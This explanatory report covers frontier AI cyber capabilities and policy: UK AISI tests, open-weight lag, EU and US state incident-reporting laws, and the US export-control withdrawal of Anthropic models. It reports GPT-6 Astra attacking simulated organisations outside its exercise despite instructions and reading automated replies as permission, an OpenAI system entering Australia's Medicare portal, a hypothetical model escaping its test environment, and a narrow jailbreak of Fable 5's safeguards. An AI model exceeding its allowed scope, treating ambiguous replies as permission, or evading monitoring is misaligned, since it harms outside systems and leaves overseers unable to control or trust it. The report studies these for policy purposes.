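Sceptics could point out that UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and that Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, took this to mean that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's claims were right.

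Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the announcement, because saying that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities, and the company planned to charge participants once the free credits ran out. Outsiders could not check the count of thousands of flaws, because Anthropic described only a small number of them in April.

For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of a flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company already had them in April. Withholding the details protects users while maintainers work on a fix, but until they are published, readers have to trust Anthropic's total.

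The three examples are stronger evidence. The maintainers had patched all of the flaws by the day of the announcement, which shows that the flaws were real and that defenders got at least some of the benefit immediately. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days, by early July, on what the project had fixed and learned. Glasswing began as an emergency measure for one model, but in October Anthropic folded it into a wider, standing programme with three levels of access for security professionals. That programme also covers Anthropic's newer models.

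### How long is a head start?

A warning is much less useful once anyone can download a model with the same capability. After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor its use. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall.

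UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap for cyber skills by comparing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with older closed models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated network attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months, so the head start has been getting shorter.

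The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19 per attempt but made less progress. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

If the gap stays between four and seven months, it gives these dates for an open-weight equivalent of two closed models:

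| Closed model | Announced or released | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 January 2027 | 3 April 2027 |

These are rough projections. UK AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, still trailed the leading US closed models in cyber skills. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller than they measured. It could also close suddenly if somebody stole a closed model's weights.

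A few months' delay can leave many more flaws unfixed when attackers become able to find them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equivalent model seven months later, maintainers have time to fix all the flaws. If attackers get one after four months, 400 flaws are still open, or 700 if the developer spends two of those months telling no one. Even when a fix is ready, it protects only the machines on which someone has installed it.

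In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, defenders had a full year's head start, which now looks optimistic. Four to seven months may be enough to repair the most important flaws in major software, whose maintainers can send out updates quickly, but it is much too short for a hospital or a water company to replace old equipment. A developer can lengthen the head start by warning defenders before the announcement, as Anthropic did when it gave some Glasswing partners the model several weeks early.

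### What UK AISI's findings on Astra changed

UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before release but had no power to block it. The institute switched off the model's cyber classifiers and gave it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra sometimes attacked simulated organisations outside the exercise to help it succeed, though no real system was at risk.

OpenAI knew about this before it released the model, because the system card it published on release day included the findings. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but a rate of 0.4% would still mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 similar runs.

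The institute published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute reported that Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

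These results may overstate the danger in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks, and Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the tests are weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The institute also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to.

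OpenAI received the warning in time to affect the release, but released Astra anyway. The findings may have influenced the monitoring OpenAI added for customers, although the company credits its own experience using Astra internally. UK AISI clearly did get its findings disclosed, so customers could learn on release day that the model sometimes exceeded its instructions, and that stating the limits explicitly made this much rarer. The finding also cast doubt on OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Astra had never attacked a forbidden target.

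In December UK AISI published a result aimed more at defenders than at the developer. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would break through. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

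This partly answers the question the April tests left open, whether a model can attack a well-defended network. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and the testers had to turn off some of the usual Windows defences. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. They had no login details, but they did not have to break in from outside.

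The institute shared the findings with the prime minister before publishing them on 1 December, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. The company replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

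The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the result to warn organisations directly, much as an agency would under O'Brien and colleagues' proposal. It told them that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect anything that did not need to be online, retire old systems and rehearse their response to an attack. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but stressed that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

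Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, but said it had become more urgent. By the day of the warning, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months. If open-weight models follow it by four to seven months, an organisation that started work that day would have one to four months to prepare.

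## What must be reported by law, to whom and how fast?

The four main laws on frontier AI, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, do not require a developer to notify anyone as soon as tests show that an unreleased model is dangerous. They set deadlines for reporting accidents and attacks, and require a report when a developer releases a model. The three states also require regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Officials can learn of a positive result from any of these reports, but often weeks after the company's leaders do.

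New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties were binding.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model belongs, or will belong, to this group. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission therefore learns that a powerful model exists, but not how it performed in a dangerous-capability test.

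The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns that phrase into deadlines. The developer must send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within:

- two days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
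- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- 10 days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the count. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, what the developer has done, and what it recommends that officials do. The analysis of causes can come later. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

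For most evaluation results, the more important document is the Model Report, which the developer must give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It contains all the relevant test results, a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer should also report changes that affect whether its safeguards will work. One example in the Code is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

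After release, a positive result can by itself create a duty to report. If new evidence seriously undermines a developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

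The AI Office gets some advance warning through the developer's safety framework. For many of the risks, the developer must estimate in the framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has already built. The AI Office could therefore know that a developer expects to cross a threshold next spring, but not be told when the developer crosses it in January.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign. The Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, according to *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the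 AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

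- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

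The item on deception excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's finding that Astra could underperform undetected would therefore not count, because OpenAI had told the model to underperform. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted either. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would have counted only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself, and escaping through a software flaw isn't obviously deception.

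The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition but allow 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's rule a marked departure from California's.

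When the reporting period starts may matter as much as its length. A company that is still investigating could argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident under California's law. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Models used only internally? | Maximum penalty | In force |
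|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Unclear if the developer never releases the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models |
| EU AI Act and Code | Release | By release | AI Office | No | Same | Same |
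| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the 24-hour notice as in California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
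| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency agency and Attorney General; the 24-hour notice as in California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| All three states | Release | By release | The public, on the developer's website | No | As for incidents | As for incidents |
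| All three states | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same state office or agency | Yes | As for incidents | As for incidents |

The state penalties are small. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The penalties also apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under these provisions if they don't. New York's law originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

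### Does a positive result alone have to be reported?

In the EU, a developer does not have to report a positive evaluation result before releasing the model. After release, it may have to, if the result undermines the case for accepting the model's risk.

In California, a positive result does not by itself trigger a report under SB 53, either before or after release. Before release, the result might appear in the developer's summary of risks from internal use, but that summary does not have to cover what criminals could do with the released model. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If researchers later find that the model is far more dangerous than anyone thought, SB 53 does not require a new report.

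New York and Illinois follow California on both points. New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could try to create a duty to report capabilities without a new law. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent third-party audit. The auditor checks whether the company met its obligations and may see unredacted documents, but a yearly check is too slow to serve as a warning.

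All three state laws can also make a company's promises binding, because a large developer must comply with its published framework. If it promises there to notify the government of a positive result and doesn't, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The company can avoid this by not making the promise. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

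### Reporting a capability and reporting an event

California law requires reports of incidents, but a dangerous capability can emerge long before it causes one. The state's lawmakers nonetheless wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities "emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models".

An event is easier to write into law than a capability because it has a date, and often a victim who can complain if the company says nothing. However, a report of an event comes after something has gone wrong. A report of a capability could come early enough to prevent the harm, but lawmakers would have to decide when the deadline starts. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced on 1 September that the model had reached it. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 9 August if it ran from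 the August conclusion, or on 4 September, a day after release began, if it ran from the September announcement.

Under the state laws, each large developer chooses its own capability thresholds. The European Code also lets developers define their risk tiers, but requires them to justify their choices to the AI Office. Two developers with equally dangerous models might therefore have different duties if one set a lower threshold.

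### One invented case under all four laws

Suppose all four laws are fully in force, and a large developer has signed the European Code and operates in all three states. On day 0 its testers find that an unreleased model can attack hardened systems. On day 10 the model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. The developer notices the same day. It releases the model in Europe and the United States on day 30.

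| Day | EU AI Office | State authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns nothing about the result | Learn nothing | Learns nothing |
| 10 | Learns nothing yet | Learn nothing | Learns nothing |
| 15 | Receives the first report on the break-in | Probably still learn nothing | Learns nothing |
| 30 | Receives the Model Report with the test results | Can read the published report | Can read a summary of the risk assessments |
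| 43 | Receives an update if the break-in is unresolved | Learn nothing new | Learns nothing new |
| About 90, at the latest | Still receives updates at least every four weeks while the break-in is unresolved; a final report is due within 60 days after it is resolved | Receive a summary of any assessed risk from internal use | Cannot see that summary |

The AI Office learns on day 15 that something is wrong because the model caused an incident. If the model had stayed in its test environment, the company could have waited until day 30 to report the same capability. The company could take up to 15 more business days, until about day 51, if it sent an interim report without delay and the AI Office accepted that the company was acting in good faith. If the company never released the model, no Model Report would be due.

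The day-15 report also depends on how the AI Office interprets the Code. The Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but that rule could be harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale.

Under the state laws, the internal-use summary might happen to arrive before release. If the developer sends one every 90 days and day 0 falls at random in that cycle, the next summary has a one-in-three chance of being due by day 30. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

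The deadlines change if the model does something different on day 10:

- If it deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, New York and Illinois must hear by day 13 and California by day 25.
- If the developer loses control of the model and this causes a death, the same state deadlines apply, and the AI Office must hear by day 20.
- If it disrupts critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly, the AI Office must hear by day 12. The states must hear only if the incident also meets their definition, for example because somebody is injured.
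- If a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by day 11.
- If it only reaches the open internet and does no harm, probably no incident report is due anywhere.

These dates apply only if the developer notices the break-in at once. If it finds it on day 40, the European deadline is day 45, two weeks after customers started using the model.

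An employee could warn the authorities sooner. From day 0, California law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This part of the law doesn't mention outside auditors such as METR, so an employee who told one could not rely on its protection.

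### Where notice is voluntary

The UK has no law that requires a developer to report a dangerous capability, so UK AISI depends on its voluntary agreements. In China, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms, and network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours. These rules mainly cover content and network security, so they do not create a general duty to report that an unreleased model has crossed a capability threshold.

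One of the bills the US Congress has considered would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. But when Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. IAPP reports that the White House had instead tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. President Trump also cancelled a plan for federal vetting of frontier models only days before the Illinois bill advanced, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

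Each state law lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead if the state has judged that standard at least as strict as its own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Voluntary notice can be slow. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

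At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, a delay that no reporting deadline could have shortened. The company then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 September at the latest, and the European deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach by 5 September.

However, none of the four laws would have guaranteed that Australia was told, because they require reports to go to European or American authorities, which may pass some on. Access to a portal would probably not meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident unless it led to injury or involved deceiving the developer.

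OpenAI was much faster with its first warning about Astra. It published the finding within a day, 27 days before the release, which is when SB 53 would have required a public report. A company can therefore give voluntary notice sooner than the law requires, but it chooses when to do so, and it may be quicker to announce an impressive ability than to admit that its system entered a government's portal.

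### The case for fast reporting, and the objections

The main argument for requiring companies to report quickly is that defenders, such as hospitals and software maintainers, need time to prepare, and officials can't warn them about a result they haven't seen. If a comparable open-weight model is likely to appear within four to seven months, a company that waits 30 days to report uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

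A reporting duty that covers every developer also protects the first one to admit a problem. A developer may otherwise fear losing customers while rivals with similar models keep quiet, but under a shared duty those rivals can't lawfully gain an advantage by staying silent.

A short deadline also helps preserve evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains the European Commission's concern that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and easily lost. A developer that must report within days has to keep good records before an incident happens.

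Critics of mandatory reporting can point to false alarms. With the numbers in the earlier worked example, two-thirds of the positive results that officials received would be wrong. Precautionary ratings would add reports with little news, such as a report that a company is treating its fifth model in a row as High in biology.

This is a better argument against acting on every report than against requiring reports. Few companies train models at this level, so an office with a handful of specialists could probably read every report. Requiring a report only when a company first reaches a new threshold, or can't rule out that it has, would remove most of the repetition. But if officials passed every false alarm on to thousands of organisations, those organisations might ignore a real warning.

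A more serious objection is that reports could leak hazardous detail. A useful report about a cyber capability might describe unfixed flaws. The company in the invented case could have to send similar information to the AI Office, California, New York and two recipients in Illinois, and each extra recipient is another place it could be stolen from. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests and restrict access to the internal-use summaries. The Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for Model Reports.

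Officials don't need to see an exploit to know that a model can produce one. A first notice could give the threshold, the strength of the evidence and the safeguards in place, while the technical details stay on the company's computers until an expert needs to see them. Such a notice would be less useful to an agency trying to fix particular flaws, so somebody would still have to share the details with the maintainers of the affected software.

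The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report findings gives companies a reason to find less. They could run fewer tests, elicit the model's abilities less thoroughly, or describe an unclear result as negative. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic's old promise to pause created the same incentive. State law makes the problem worse in one respect, because a large developer that writes a demanding framework has more ways to break it than one that writes a vague one.

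The Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout development and a full risk assessment before release, so a company can't lawfully avoid a finding by not testing. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that the principle may not hold in practice.

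Protection from blame would help only if it also covered reports of capabilities. A company that reports a dangerous result and then releases the model creates a dated record of what it knew, which a court could later use. That record may make the company more careful about the release, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer an inconclusive test.

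## What can a government do about a model it judges too dangerous?

To act on a dangerous model, a government needs a legal power or at least some influence over the developer. In June 2026 the United States had no law written for this purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls, and within hours Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit a release, and in August it completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. The European Commission has had statutory powers over such models since 2 August 2026.

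### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme Anthropic had started for Mythos Preview.

Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, which meant blocking many harmless ones. The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own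 staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the company was also threatened with prosecution.

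Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity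 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 from the next day and continued to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5.

### Was the order justified?

The public knows the government's reasons mainly from Lutnick's first letter, which Reuters and Bloomberg obtained, and from later testimony. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls. Kessler declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call,"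 he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and he named CAISI as the office that does such work.

Officials may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would copy the model through distillation (training a new model on its answers). That account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

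Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. On 12 June, it argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It thought no developer could make safeguards perfect, so consistently recalling models over one narrow failure would stop every developer from releasing anything new. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

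Anthropic later tested this argument and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. This is the best public evidence on the dispute, and it favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in that result. Its statement of 12 June had also mentioned only the flaws that Fable 5 identified, and it did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June.

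Hoefer distinguishes two views of when a government should control a model. The first is that it should act only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second is that a sensitive capability is reason enough, even if rival products have it too. Anthropic's tests address the concerns of officials who hold the first view, but not of those who hold the second. Hoefer takes the second view seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

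Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers succeed in 20 of 1,000 attempts with models already on the market, and in 21 with Fable 5 and the narrow bypass. Withdrawing Fable 5 then prevents one attack. If the bypass unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, attackers might succeed 100 times, and withdrawal would prevent 80 attacks. An official who puts the chance of that at 10% should expect withdrawal to prevent about nine attacks (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 8.9), almost all of them because of the less likely possibility. If testers then examine the bypass and the chance falls to 1%, the expected benefit falls to 1.8 attacks. So it can be reasonable to suspend a model first and check afterwards, provided the government checks quickly and restores access if the danger turns out to be small. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

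The order also did not match the danger well. A bypass works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but Lutnick's letter would have let the American keep using Fable 5 and cut off a hospital's security team in Canada. Anthropic could not tell American users from others, so everybody lost access, including the American organisations using Mythos 5 for defence, which waited two weeks to get it back.

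### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that BIS administers. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters often come before a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. Commerce can therefore act quickly, but fewer people have a chance to catch a mistake.

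Mayer Brown explains the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to that concern. But a rule about particular countries is an odd basis for shutting out users in Canada or Germany, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it that way.

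The main legal dispute is whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Export law covers technology sent abroad and "deemed exports", which occur when somebody in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner there. An employee who handles a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. An ordinary user sends a request and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat that as a release.

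BIS's past positions support the narrower reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. BIS would not need the bill if it already had that power.

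Commerce could reply that distillation makes access more like a transfer. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a rival model on them, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable version of a program. A skilled person can, with difficulty, recover the source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

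The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. The user receives the answer, so this theory would avoid the problem of what counts as a release. It could work for a detailed weapon design, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any such answers.

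On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also limits such suits, because it exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but a judge is unlikely to rule on Anthropic's main complaint, that officials weighed the evidence badly.

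### What ended the suspension

Anthropic gives most of the credit to a new classifier. The company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, then trained the classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

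The new classifier probably did little to reduce the danger, if Anthropic is right that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. It does not consider finding flaws that other models can also find very dangerous, but it blocks many of these requests as a safety margin. Anthropic believes Amazon's bypass unlocked only requests within this margin. The classifier may have mattered most because it gave the company something specific to show the government.

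Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not a published CAISI report. If it is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. Kessler had named CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments, so either CAISI changed its mind after more testing or Commerce gave more weight to other concerns.

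On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for government tests, staff to work alongside the testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic does not describe these promises as conditions of the deal, and some of them build on nearly two years of cooperation.

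### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic calculates the level by adding scores for four questions:

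- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker learn the technique?

If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, assessors rate it CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise, they may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable but has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

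Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed publicly in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 by this method, because other models could do the same things. That would have given the company a clear reason to object to the recall. But the scale would not have settled the argument, because it is based on the assumption that only added risk matters. An official who wants to control the capability itself has no reason to accept that assumption, especially from a company whose product is at stake.

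Measuring against available tools could also miss a gradual rise in danger, because if each new model is only slightly better at hacking than the last, jailbreaks of each one could receive low scores. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem in biology when it rated ChatGPT agent High partly because small gains add up. The scale could account for this by also comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

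### The request to limit GPT-5.6

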